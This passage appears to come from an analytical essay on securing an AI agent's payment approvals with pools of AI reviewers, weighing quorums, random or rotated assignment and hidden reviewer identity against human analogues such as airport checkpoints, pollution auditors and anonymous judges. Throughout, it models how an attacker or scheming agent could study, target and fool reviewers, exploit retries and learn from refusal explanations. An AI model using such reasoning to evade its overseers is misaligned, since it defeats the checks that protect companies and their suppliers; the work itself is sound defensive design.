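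The strength of this effect matters a great deal, but nobody seems to have measured it for guards. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn showed that if each addition instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's total effectiveness peaks higher and never collapses. For the payment, shirking would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of requiring unanimity. Three of the studied reviewers would together do no better than one careful reviewer only if each became careless enough to approve the fraud 74% of the time, up from 40%.

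Finally, Sagan worries that people who feel safer take more risks. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, so that one could hold if the other leaked. The night before the launch in January 1986, managers at the company that made the boosters supported a delay because of the cold, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle was destroyed. Historians disagree about why the managers dropped their objection. Sagan points to the backup ring, while other accounts stress pressure to launch or the engineering culture at NASA.

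A company could make the same mistake with its payments. With one reviewer and a cap of 20, an attacker's best return is 1. If the company adds two reviewers, requires two approvals out of three, and feels safe enough to remove the cap, the best return rises to 5.2, which makes the company a better target than before.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a guard force using Sagan's three mechanisms. Infiltration by insiders was enough to make extra guards reduce security. Neither shirking nor risk-taking alone had this effect, but shirking wasted guards and made infiltration worse, and risk-taking left the system with no margin when something else went wrong. When managers improved their ability to supervise guards as fast as they hired them, security stayed near its target. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions, and most of its numbers are invented.

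### Double checks in hospitals

Medicine has better data, because many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. The results are modest. In an Australian trial published in 1992, wards for older patients recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the medicine and 2.12 when two did, a fall of 29%. A second nurse who noticed even half of the first one's mistakes would have cut the rate by 50%. A systematic review by Alma Koyama and colleagues (2020) found too little good evidence to say that double checking reduces errors or harm.

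Simulations look more favourable. Anna Douglass and colleagues (2018) gave nurses a staged emergency that included a vial of the wrong drug and a wrongly calculated dose. Nurses checking alone caught the wrong vial 54% of the time, and pairs caught it every time. Nurses alone caught the dose error 9% of the time, compared with 33% for pairs. The study involved only a few dozen pairs, who may have been more alert than nurses on an ordinary shift.

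The difference may lie in how nurses do the check on a real ward. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them, but the second nurse worked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by reading out the calculated dose and asking for agreement. Errors were not significantly less common in doses that received a required double check than in those where the nurses skipped it or left it incomplete.

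Where the policy did not require a double check, nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The nurses may have paid more attention to checks they thought were worthwhile, or the doses they chose may have differed in ways the statistical adjustment missed. An AI reviewer is easier to keep independent than a colleague at the bedside, because a few lines of code can hide the other reviewers' verdicts until it has given its own.

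## The case for rotating reviewers or choosing them at random

With a quorum, the company pays for several reviews of every payment. It could instead pay for one review and leave the attacker unsure who will do it. Under random assignment, ordinary code picks each request's reviewer at random from a pool, which makes it less useful for an attacker to study a single reviewer. Under scheduled rotation, the company replaces its reviewer at set intervals, which limits how long an attacker can exploit a reviewer they have corrupted or learned to fool.

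### Committing to a lottery

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing a reply. Security games usually cast the defender as the leader and the attacker as the follower. Committing first can help the leader, and *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example. Each cell shows the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

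| | Attacker chooses C | Attacker chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Defender chooses A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender chooses B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

A gives the defender 1 more than B, whatever the attacker does. An attacker who knows this expects A and replies with C, so the defender gets 2. Now suppose the defender commits to tossing a coin between A and B, and the attacker knows the odds but not the result. The attacker averages 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so they choose D, and the defender averages 3.5.

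This works only if the attacker believes the defender will follow the coin. Once the attacker has chosen D, the defender would do better to ignore the coin and play A, and an attacker who suspected this would go back to C. A program that makes the draw is more believable than a manager who promises to choose at random. The program is also better at choosing randomly, because people who try to be random tend to fall into patterns.

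Suppose reviewer A at the payment gate misses 40% of frauds that use a false invoice and 5% of frauds that change a supplier's bank details, while reviewer B misses 5% of the false invoices and 40% of the changed details. If the company always uses the same reviewer, the attacker can choose the fraud that reviewer misses more often and succeed 40% of the time. If the company instead picks a reviewer at random for each payment, with equal odds, either fraud succeeds 22.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225). Any other split makes one of the frauds more likely to succeed. For example, using A for 60% of payments lets 26% of false invoices through.

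Requiring both reviewers to approve would cut the figure to 2% if their mistakes were independent, so the lottery is the weaker defence. But the lottery needs only one review per payment and doesn't increase the number of good payments refused. It depends on the reviewers having different weaknesses, so a lottery between two copies of the same model would achieve nothing.

The best lottery is sometimes uneven. Suppose a false invoice brings the attacker 200 and changed bank details bring 100. Under an even lottery, the attacker can get an average of 0.225 × 200 = 45 per attempt from false invoices. Using B every time would reduce the attacker's best average to 0.4 × 100 = 40. Drawing A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7 would reduce it further, to 30 from either fraud.

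### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a weighted lottery in August 2007 to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints, and in November they extended it to dog patrols. They had too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and an attacker could observe the airport for weeks before choosing a target.

Their software, ARMOR, treats the police as the leader in a Stackelberg game. It allows for several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed groups, and uses estimates of the damage each could do at each place. It then calculates how often the police should choose each combination of checkpoints to get the best result once attackers have responded. Pita and colleagues give an example with three possible checkpoints, one of them much less valuable, and enough officers for two. ARMOR might choose the two valuable checkpoints together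 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time.

The most impressive results are the model's own calculations. For one Friday, it scored three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR at 1.37 for the police, and six teams assigned with equal probabilities at −1.47. The weights therefore matter a great deal if the model's assumptions about attackers are right, but these scores can't confirm those assumptions.

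*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) presents other evidence. In laboratory games where volunteers tried to steal treasure from pirates, ARMOR's schedules did better than equal probabilities in every condition tested. At the airport, seven checkpoint stops in January 2009 turned up firearms. The paper treats this as a sign that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate. That seems too generous, since three of the seven stops led to no arrest and people carry guns in cars for many reasons. Two of ARMOR's developers were among the evaluators.

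Pita and colleagues had already warned that the arrests at the checkpoints did not come from a controlled experiment. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day without moving it and followed a fixed, repeating sequence. When they adopted ARMOR's random schedule, they also had a larger budget, ran several checkpoints and moved them during the day. Any of these changes could have led to more discoveries.

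Nobody measured what ARMOR cost, how many weapons got past the checkpoints, or how many attackers it deterred. Deterrence may be the main benefit of such a system, but measuring it would mean counting attacks that never happened. A payment gate is easier to evaluate because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, fraud is far more frequent than terrorism, and people can often tell afterwards which decisions were wrong.

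### One reviewer drawn from three

In the worked example, an attacker who knew which reviewer would decide could expect a return of 30. Suppose the company picks one of three such reviewers at random after the attacker has submitted the request, and allows only one attempt. Studying each reviewer costs 10 and raises the chance of success by a third of 0.35, which is worth about 11.7. The attacker therefore does best to study all three, which brings the chance of success back to 0.4 and the return to 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10. Studying two would return 8.3, studying one 6.7, and studying none 5.

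| Reviewers in the pool | Return from studying all | Return from studying none | Attacker's best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With a fourth reviewer in the pool, studying one of them adds only 8.75, which is less than it costs, so the attacker now sends the request unprepared. A pool of four therefore limits the attacker about as well as the two-of-three rule, which left a best return of 5.2. It also needs only one review per payment, while the two-of-three rule needs at least two. But it still refuses 1% of good payments, compared with 0.03% under the two-of-three rule.

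This protection comes entirely from the cost of studying reviewers. A scheming agent that could study them without effort would expect to gain 40 whether the pool had one member or twenty. An attacker who could spread the cost over 1,000 firms using the same three reviewers would make 39,970, compared with 39,990 if the firms all used the same one.

These figures assume that a single request can exploit the weaknesses of all three reviewers, which isn't always possible. A false invoice that convinces one reviewer may be just what another is good at catching, as in the two-reviewer case. If each request can be aimed at only one reviewer, its chance of success can't exceed (0.4 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3, or 16.7%, however many reviewers the attacker has studied. The lottery would then help against a scheming agent too, cutting its expected gain from 40 to 16.7. A company could find out which case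 applies by collecting requests that fool one of its reviewers and trying them on the others.

The draw itself also needs protecting. An attacker who controlled it could study one reviewer, send every fraudulent payment there, and expect 30 again.

### When the attacker tries again

Suppose the attacker has studied one of the three reviewers and can submit the fraudulent payment five times. The company must decide whether to draw a new reviewer for each attempt or keep the first one.

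If it draws again each time, every attempt succeeds with probability (0.4 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 = 1/6. All five fail with probability (5/6)⁵ = 0.40, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 0.60.

If the company keeps the first assignment, the attacker gets the studied reviewer one time in three. That reviewer approves at least one of the five attempts with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. The rest of the time the attacker faces a reviewer they have not studied, who approves at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23. The overall chance of at least one approval is 1/3 × 0.92 + 2/3 × 0.23 = 0.46.

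If the company reviewed all five attempts even after approving one, the attacker would average five-sixths of an approval whether the company kept the first reviewer or drew a new one each time. Keeping the first reviewer concentrates those approvals among attackers who happen to draw the reviewer they studied. They might win two or three approvals but need only one, while the other attackers are stuck with a reviewer they don't understand. The company should therefore draw a reviewer once per payment and send every retry to the same one. When some reviewers are easier to fool than others, this rule helps for any size of pool and any number of retries.

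A model's verdicts on similar requests are not really independent, so retrying with the same reviewer would probably help the attacker even less than this calculation suggests.

Limiting retries matters about as much as keeping the same reviewer. With three attempts instead of five, the attacker's chance of success falls to 42% if the company redraws the reviewer and 36% if it doesn't.

The rule is hard to apply because code has to recognise a retry, and an attacker could change the amount or invent another supplier to make the request look new. Keeping the same reviewer for the agent's whole session would make this harder. But unless the company hides the result of the draw, a longer assignment gives the attacker more time to identify the reviewer and study only that one, for 10 instead of 30.

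### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Drawing a new reviewer after every refusal lets an attacker keep trying until a lenient one happens to come up, whereas some companies can simply choose a lenient inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking all the measurements, so many auditors were presumably making up some of their numbers.

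Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly selected about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules for two years. Each of these factories had to use an auditor the researchers chose at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more.

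Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. The factories also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules, which suggests that the rules changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

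The experiment can't show how much of this came from random assignment, because every factory under the new rules got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, they would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even with some rechecking, and a randomly assigned auditor might still invent readings if the fee didn't cover the work. They also found evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that the bonus for accuracy improved reporting by itself.

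The lottery in Gujarat also worked differently from the one at the airport. The factories knew who their auditor was and arranged the visits in advance, but they could no longer choose or dismiss the auditor. Similarly, at a payment gate, neither the agent nor the team that wants the payment should be able to pick the reviewer or replace a strict one with a lenient one. A company can ensure this without a lottery by having someone else choose the reviewer.

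Gujarat approved the reform in 2012 and implemented it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of impact evaluations. J-PAL describes new software that assigns the auditors, so that neither they nor the regulators can decide who audits whom. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules don't address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid, and leave fees to any guidelines the government later issues. If those guidelines let factories pay their auditors directly, India will have adopted random assignment without a part of the reform that Duflo and colleagues thought it needed to work.

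### Bribes between strangers

A laboratory experiment by the economist Klaus Abbink comes closer to isolating the effect of changing partners. In 1998 the German government ordered regular staff rotation in sensitive offices, on the theory that long relationships lead to corruption. In *Staff Rotation* (1999), Abbink tested this with students playing for money.

In each of 30 rounds, one player could offer a bribe of up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, to another player acting as an official. The official could accept or refuse the bribe, and then chose between an honest decision and a corrupt one. The honest decision paid each player 36 talers. The corrupt one paid the briber 56 and the official 30, and cost each of the other 16 people in the session 3. Returning the favour therefore cost the official six talers. Each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk of discovery, in which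 case both players lost everything they had earned.

When the computer rematched players each round instead of keeping the same pairs throughout, the average bribe fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of decisions in which officials chose the corrupt option fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials facing strangers received fewer bribes and were also less likely to make the corrupt decision when they did receive one. The 2004 published version of Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* also concludes that rotation significantly reduces both bribes and the harmful decisions they buy.

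Abbink's experiment had only 54 new participants, and he took the figures for fixed pairs from an earlier study rather than assigning people to the two conditions at random. The results of later experiments were broadly consistent for officials but not for bribers. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour to a stranger. German participants playing firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes, but the change among Chinese participants was not significant.

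Abbink's result fits human approvers well. Jia Tan would have needed much longer to win control of XZ Utils if several maintainers had taken turns. The result is weaker evidence about AI reviewers. An official favours a familiar briber partly because the briber may pay again. A reviewing model that doesn't remember earlier requests has no such relationship for random selection to disrupt, so if it favours an agent, it must do so for another reason.

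### Replacing reviewers on a schedule

A published rota does little to stop an attacker who studies one reviewer. If three reviewers take a week each, the attacker can study one, wait for that reviewer's week and still expect 30. The airport's old sequence of checkpoints had the same flaw.

Rotation helps when the company retires a reviewer. In the earlier example, a weakness that each theft had a 20% chance of exposing was worth 200 to a thief who could keep using it. If the company replaced the reviewer after every two attempts, and the replacement didn't share the weakness, the weakness would be worth only 40 + 0.8 × 40 = 72.

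Cryptographers have a precise version of this idea. Under Shamir's scheme, a company can split its payment key into three shares so that an attacker needs two of them to recover it. But the attacker could steal one share now and another much later. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) shows how the holders can renew their shares regularly without changing the key. If they do this weekly, an attacker who might have had five years to steal two shares must steal both within the same week.

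In the earlier example, the secret was 7, the line was y = 7 + 3x, and the three holders had the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). To renew them, each holder picks a random line through (0, 0) and secretly tells each of the others how much to add to their share. Suppose the three lines add up to y = 2x. The holders then add 2, 4 and 6, and their new points are (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). These lie on y = 7 + 5x, which still crosses the axis at 7. An attacker who combined the old point (1, 10) with the new point (2, 17) would get the wrong secret, because the line through them crosses the axis at 3.

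The method works only if the holders erase their old shares and the attacker controls fewer than half of the holders in any one period. Herzberg and colleagues also assume that the company can remove an intruder it detects, for instance by rebooting the machine with clean software, because an intruder who remains would receive the new share.

Replacing an AI reviewer has the same weakness. If an attacker has altered the file that gives every reviewer its instructions, the replacement will follow it too. An attacker's knowledge is also harder to cancel than a share, because a new model may have many of its predecessor's blind spots, while a new share has no useful connection to the old one. Anthropic's strengthened classifier, for example, still missed about half of the Apollo attacks that had fooled the old version. The Binance thieves likewise kept what they had learned when the company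 replaced an engineer's computer.

### What a pool of reviewers costs

Abbink lists several drawbacks of rotating people. Officials need time to settle into each new post and training for a wider range of work, and better-qualified staff expect higher pay. These drawbacks are probably smaller for AI reviewers, since a replacement can read the same policy and project notes right away. But someone has to test every model in the pool, and instructions that work well with one may work badly with another.

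That effort could go into a single reviewer instead. If the company used it to halve the success rate of a studied attack, from 0.4 to 0.2, the attacker's best return would fall to 10, the same as with a pool of three. A scheming agent that could study the reviewer without extra effort would expect 20, but it might expect 40 against the pool. Choosing reviewers at random therefore makes most sense when the company already has several good ones, or has stopped finding ways to improve the one it uses.

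An even lottery is also only as good as the average reviewer in the pool. Suppose one reviewer is so strong that a studied attack succeeds only 10% of the time. If the company used only that reviewer, the attacker's best option would be an unprepared request, with an expected return of 5. If the company added two ordinary reviewers and chose evenly among the three, the attacker would study the two ordinary ones and expect a return of 8.3. Choosing the strong reviewer more often would reduce the damage, but in this case the company does best by using it every time.

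Reviewers with different standards also treat the same request differently. If two of them each refuse 1% of good payments and a third refuses 7%, a supplier's chance of being paid on time depends partly on luck. Staff who notice this will want to resubmit until they get an easier reviewer, which the rule on retries is meant to prevent.

The lottery does make such differences easy to find, because each reviewer gets a similar mix of requests. Out of 10,000 good payments, the strict reviewer would refuse about 233 and each of the others about 33. A reviewer that an attacker had corrupted might stand out in the same way, by approving far more than its colleagues. But this comparison would miss one that behaved normally until the one payment the attacker cared about.

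## The case for concealing who reviews

In the worked example, the lottery held the attacker's expected return to 10 because the attacker had to submit the fraudulent payment before anyone drew a reviewer. If the company instead draws one of the same three reviewers each morning and posts the name, the attacker can study one reviewer and wait for that name to come up, as with a published rota. The wait averages three days, and the expected return goes back to 30.

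Drawing the reviewer after the payment arrives only partly solves this. If the company names the reviewer at once but the verdict takes a week, the attacker can spend the week studying that reviewer and again expect 30. The announcement also helps a scheming agent. When each request could exploit only one reviewer's weakness, the lottery cut such an agent's expected gain from 40 to 16.7. If the agent knows who was drawn, it can write its request to suit that reviewer, and its expected gain returns to 40.

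The company therefore needs a concealed reviewer, one whose identity the requester does not know before the verdict. But for well over a century, security engineers have distrusted defences that rely on secrecy.

### What to publish and what to hide

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system should not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy who captured it would gain nothing. Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* gives the modern version, that only the key may be secret. Many people have to know how a cipher works, and if that secret gets out, the army needs a new cipher. A key is much easier to replace, and Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents could change it whenever they liked.

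This rule does count against one kind of concealment, hiding which models are in a company's pool, because that list is part of the design. The company's engineers know the list, and so do the suppliers that bill it for using the models. If the list leaks, the company has to find and test new reviewers.

The result of a single draw is more like a key. Only the code that makes the draw needs it, it is useless once the verdict is in, and if it leaks early the code can draw again. The company can therefore publish the members of the pool, the odds and the rule on retries, and hide only the result. The attacker's return of 10 was already calculated for an attacker who knows all three reviewers and what it costs to study each. Hiding the pool as well might slow an attacker for a while, but the company shouldn't rely on it.

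A draw is a very weak key, though, because the size of the pool limits how much protection concealment can give. A modern cipher key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all, whereas an attacker who guesses the reviewer will be right one time in three.

### A lottery that nobody else can watch

Some system has to store the result of the draw until the verdict, and an attacker who breaks into it learns who all the reviewers are. The cryptocurrency Algorand avoids this by having each participant run a private lottery. *Algorand* (Chen and Micali, 2016) calls the method cryptographic sortition, after the practice of choosing officials by lot in Athens, Florence and Venice. A second paper titled *Algorand* (Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, 2017) describes a full system that confirms payments in about a minute.

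Algorand's users keep a shared record of payments, and a committee of users has to agree on each new batch, or block. An attacker who knew the committee in advance could bribe its members or break into their computers, so the system has to keep its choice secret from everyone but the members.

Each user has a secret key and a matching public key, registered well in advance. Everyone can see a seed, a number derived from the latest block. To find out whether they are on the committee, a user signs the seed and the current step with the secret key, then uses a function to turn the signature into a random-looking number. If the number meets a published condition, the user is on the committee. Nobody can work this out without the secret key, and users can't keep trying for a better number, because each key gives only one valid result. The chance of selection is proportional to how much of the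 currency a user holds. *Dandelion* (2021) explains that this stops anyone from improving their odds by posing as many users.

The chosen users then send out their votes with the signature attached as proof, which anyone can check against the public key. An attacker can first identify a committee member at this point, when the vote is already spreading. Taking over that member's computer achieves little, because the next step has a new committee. In Chen and Micali's design, members also sign each vote with a single-use key and then destroy the key, so an intruder who arrives later can't make them vote a second time.

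*Blockchain Trilemma Solver Algorand has Dilemma over Undecidable Messages* (2019) points out that even the users can't know whether they'll be selected until the previous round ends. A dishonest user therefore can't promise a briber a seat on next week's committee. But secrecy protects only members who want to stay hidden, because a member who wants a bribe can, once selected, show the briber the same proof that convinces everyone else.

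The method combines a lottery, secrecy and a quorum, and a small example shows why it needs all three. Suppose a company draws three reviewers from a pool of nine, with all 84 possible groups equally likely. The attacker can corrupt a limited number of reviewers. Corrupted reviewers approve anything, and honest ones always refuse a fraudulent payment.

| Approvals required | Three corrupted, draw public | Three corrupted, draw secret | Six corrupted, draw secret |
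|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 100% | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Three of three | 100% | 1.2% | 23.8% |

If the draw is public, the attacker can corrupt the three reviewers who are drawn. If it is secret, the attacker has to corrupt three reviewers in advance, with a one in 84 chance that the draw picks exactly those three. Secrecy helps much less when the attacker already controls most of the pool, as the last column shows. Algorand accordingly assumes that honest users hold more than two-thirds of the currency. It also draws large committees from a much larger group of users, so a committee rarely differs much from the group as a whole. A company drawing three reviewers from nine would depend far more on luck.

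Chen and Micali designed Algorand to withstand an attacker who can corrupt any user instantly and at any time, up to a limit on the total. The attacker can't tell which users to corrupt until they have sent their votes. *Blockene* (2020) describes a similar system for mobile phones but restricts when the attacker can corrupt users. A block ten rounds earlier determines each committee, and the proof assumes that the attacker can't change which users are corrupt after that block.

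Most companies wouldn't need Algorand's method, because they can run the draw on their own server, whereas Algorand's users have no central party they all trust. The company's server would hold a list of who is reviewing what, though, and such lists do leak. Algorand's method also doesn't reliably pick a single winner, as *Homomorphic Sortition* (2022) notes, so a company that wanted exactly one reviewer per payment would have to adapt it.

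### A leak of hidden reviewers

ICLR, a large AI conference, keeps the names of a paper's reviewers from its authors. On 27 November 2025 it learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website it uses for peer review, had exposed reviewers' names. ICLR (2025) says that someone had copied the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference, and circulated them online. It investigated and found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and learned of possible attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers.

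This is unusually direct evidence that concealment had been protecting the reviewers, although publicity about the leak may also have attracted troublemakers. ICLR received reports that people might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November, so some may have learned the reviewers' identities well before anyone noticed the leak.

ICLR repaired the damage partly by giving each paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, so that attackers would no longer know whom to influence. It kept the same reviewers, because starting again with new ones would have created an unreasonable amount of work, but it froze the discussion and restored every review to its state before the bug. A secret assignment can be replaced only if there are enough spare people or models to take over.

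In a later retrospective, ICLR reports that papers with a given set of reviewer opinions were accepted about as often as in earlier years, and takes this as a sign that the approach worked. This is reasonable evidence against widespread distortion, but a few bought decisions among 5,355 accepted papers wouldn't show up in the overall pattern.

### Faceless tax assessment in India

India's tax authorities conceal the officials who check people's tax returns. ABCAUS's *Comparison between present income tax assessment and faceless assessment* describes the older system, in which a case went to the office covering a particular territory and the taxpayer could meet the officers. Under the new system, software assigns cases at random, a team makes the assessment, and the taxpayer meets nobody. A 2020 law added this system to the Income Tax Act. TaxGuru's *Faceless Assessment in Income Tax Act*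 lists its aims as transparency, efficiency and accountability.

Under the scheme, whose text TaxTMI reproduces, all communication goes through one national centre, including messages between the unit that assesses a case and the units that verify facts, give technical advice and review the result. A taxpayer who wants to bribe somebody therefore has no obvious person to approach. But officials can still see whose return they are checking, so a corrupt one could approach the taxpayer first.

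The amount of bribery the scheme has prevented is hard to measure because nobody records bribes that were never paid. India also introduced concealment at the same time as random assignment, teams and written communication, so even a clear fall in corruption wouldn't show which change had caused it. The pollution audits in Gujarat also combined several changes, but the researchers had a randomly chosen comparison group.

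The main objection is that a taxpayer may lose the chance to be heard. In a case reported by TaxTMI (2021), a taxpayer challenged a demand for about 9.2 million rupees, arguing that the authorities had not first sent the required notice or a draft of the assessment. One complaint doesn't show how common such failures are, and a named official can also forget to send a notice. But a taxpayer who can visit an office has another way to find out that something has gone wrong.

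The case also shows that people can challenge a decision without knowing who made it. The taxpayer didn't need an official's name to dispute the procedure and the demand. It is much harder to argue that a decision-maker was biased without knowing who they were.

### Anonymous judges in Colombia and Peru

Colombia began concealing some of its judges around 1990 to keep them alive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Searching for Justice Behind the Two-Way Mirror* (1991), assassins had killed 245 judges and other court workers since 1981. The 102 judges in the new courts sat behind two-way mirrors, and a machine gave them all the same robotic male voice. One of them told the newspaper that it did not matter if drug traffickers learned who the judges were, as long as they couldn't find out "which one of us is handling which case". This is the same policy as publishing the list of possible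 reviewers while concealing who is assigned to each review.

The conviction rate in these courts was up to 70%, compared with less than 10% in ordinary courts. But most of the early defendants were middlemen and contract killers, and the biggest traffickers had yet to stand trial. The higher rate also doesn't show that the verdicts were more accurate. Judges who no longer feared the defendants might free fewer guilty people, but a defendant who can't see the judge or the witnesses may also find it harder to answer a false charge, so more innocent people could be jailed.

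People at the time disagreed about whether the secrecy worked. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Faceless' Justice in Drug War Faces Scrutiny in Colombia*, the national director of public prosecutions says that anonymity made judges much harder to reach. Carlos Rodriguez Mejia, a human rights lawyer, disagrees, saying that everyone knew who the judges were and that killings fell because the trafficker Pablo Escobar died in 1993. The article also describes an anonymous judge, No. 103, who fled the country in 1991 after trying to investigate a massacre. Killers then murdered her father and the judge who took over the case.

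These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Making a judge harder to find would deter an ordinary criminal but not a cartel with informants in the courts, just as an attacker who can rob a thousand firms will put in study that one theft wouldn't justify. The prosecutors' director also conceded that about 80% of the cases in these courts did not merit anonymous judges. Colombia was therefore imposing the burdens of secrecy on many defendants who posed little danger to a judge.

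Peru used anonymous judges in terrorism and treason cases. According to the Wilson Center's *Blind Justice Always Has a Face*, a United Nations investigator found that the judges did not feel safe and that people could uncover their identities fairly easily. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights later ruled in several Peruvian cases that such trials violated the right to an impartial tribunal. A defendant who doesn't know the judge's identity can't object that the judge has a personal interest in the case.

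Peru had ended the system by October 1997, when Amnesty International called the change only one step towards fair trials. A specialised chamber took over some of the work, but the International Commission of Jurists (2001) found that government-appointed commissions could create and merge courts, and that politically sensitive cases often went to particular courts. Knowing a judge's name is little help to a defendant if the government can choose the judge. Assigning judges at random would address that problem, whether or not their names stayed secret.

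El Salvador has since adopted anonymous judges, and Mexico has amended its constitution to allow them in organised-crime cases. The Wilson Center notes that Mexico made this change while introducing popular elections for judges, which make them better known.

### Hiding an AI reviewer

Some objections to anonymous judges hardly apply to a model that reviews payments. An AI agent asking to pay an invoice has no right to a public trial, and the reviewer faces no physical danger. The reviewer's identity also needn't stay secret as long, because a trial may take months while a model can give its verdict in seconds. If the system draws the reviewer after the agent submits its request, an attacker has almost no time to study that reviewer.

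A supplier whose invoice the reviewer refuses may still want to know whether that reviewer treats small firms unfairly, and the company has to know which reviewer approved a fraud so that it can repair or remove that reviewer. The company can meet both needs while concealing who reviews if it records every assignment, keeps the record out of the agent's reach, and lets auditors and whoever handles appeals see it. It can also prevent conflicts of interest without relying on the requester to object. If it worries that a reviewer may favour an agent built on the same model, the code that makes the draw can exclude that reviewer beforehand.

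Hiding the members of the pool is much less promising. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have named the models behind their reviewers, and customers need this information to judge, for instance, whether published tests still apply or whether the reviewer and the agent are the same model. Few models are good, fast and cheap enough to review every request, so an attacker who knew nothing about a company's choice could still list the likely candidates and study them all. In the example, studying five would cost 50, which is too much for one payment of 100 but trivial for an attacker with a thousand targets.

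In today's coding agents there is usually no choice of reviewer to conceal, because the default reviewer is a single model chosen by the vendor. Concealment helps only after a company has built a pool of reviewers with different weaknesses.

### What a refusal gives away

A requester who sees enough verdicts may also learn to tell reviewers apart, because models differ in what they refuse and how they explain their refusals. This could undo the concealment when a refused payment goes back to the same reviewer, as the earlier rule on retries requires.

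If the company allows one retry and the first refusal identifies the reviewer, the attacker can submit the payment unprepared, see who refuses it, study only that reviewer, and try again. The expected return is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (0.4 × 100 − 10) = 33.5, whatever the size of the pool. If refusals didn't identify the reviewer and the pool had six members, studying any of them would cost more than it gained, and two unprepared attempts would have an expected return of 9.75.

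With a pool of three, however, hiding who refused makes no difference, because the attacker does slightly better by studying all three reviewers in advance. That returns 0.64 × 100 − 30 = 34 over two attempts, whether or not the attacker learns who refused. Hiding who refused becomes worthwhile only with four or more reviewers, and many companies will struggle to find four good ones.

The content of an explanation is probably a bigger problem than its style. A reviewer who explains exactly what looked wrong with a refused payment helps the attacker learn how to fool that reviewer, even if a different one handles the next payment. If explanations halved the cost of studying each reviewer, from 10 to 5, the attacker's return against a hidden draw from three would rise from 10 to 25, undoing three-quarters of the company's gain from hiding the draw.

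But honest users need explanations too, and in the earlier example they received about ten times as many refusals as fraudsters did. Staff who don't know why a payment failed can't correct it, so they may resubmit it with random changes or look for a way around the gate. Coding agents also rely on reasons. Codex, for instance, would presumably have found it harder to recover after a denial if the reviewer had refused without explanation.

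A company could limit what it reveals by having reviewers choose from a fixed list of reasons, such as "the bank account does not match the supplier's record". Ordinary code would send the chosen reason to the requester, in the same wording whichever reviewer refused, and an honest employee would still know what to fix. A thief would also learn that the company checks bank accounts, but a thief should expect that anyway, and under Kerckhoffs's rule the check ought to work against someone who knows about it. The company could keep the reviewer's full explanation in a record for auditors, who could use it to find mistakes without helping the next attacker.

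For ordinary coding tasks, where false refusals are common and most mistakes can be reversed, the full explanation is probably worth giving despite what it reveals. For a large payment, the company could give only the short reason and send any dispute to a person who can read the full explanation.

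## Do different AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

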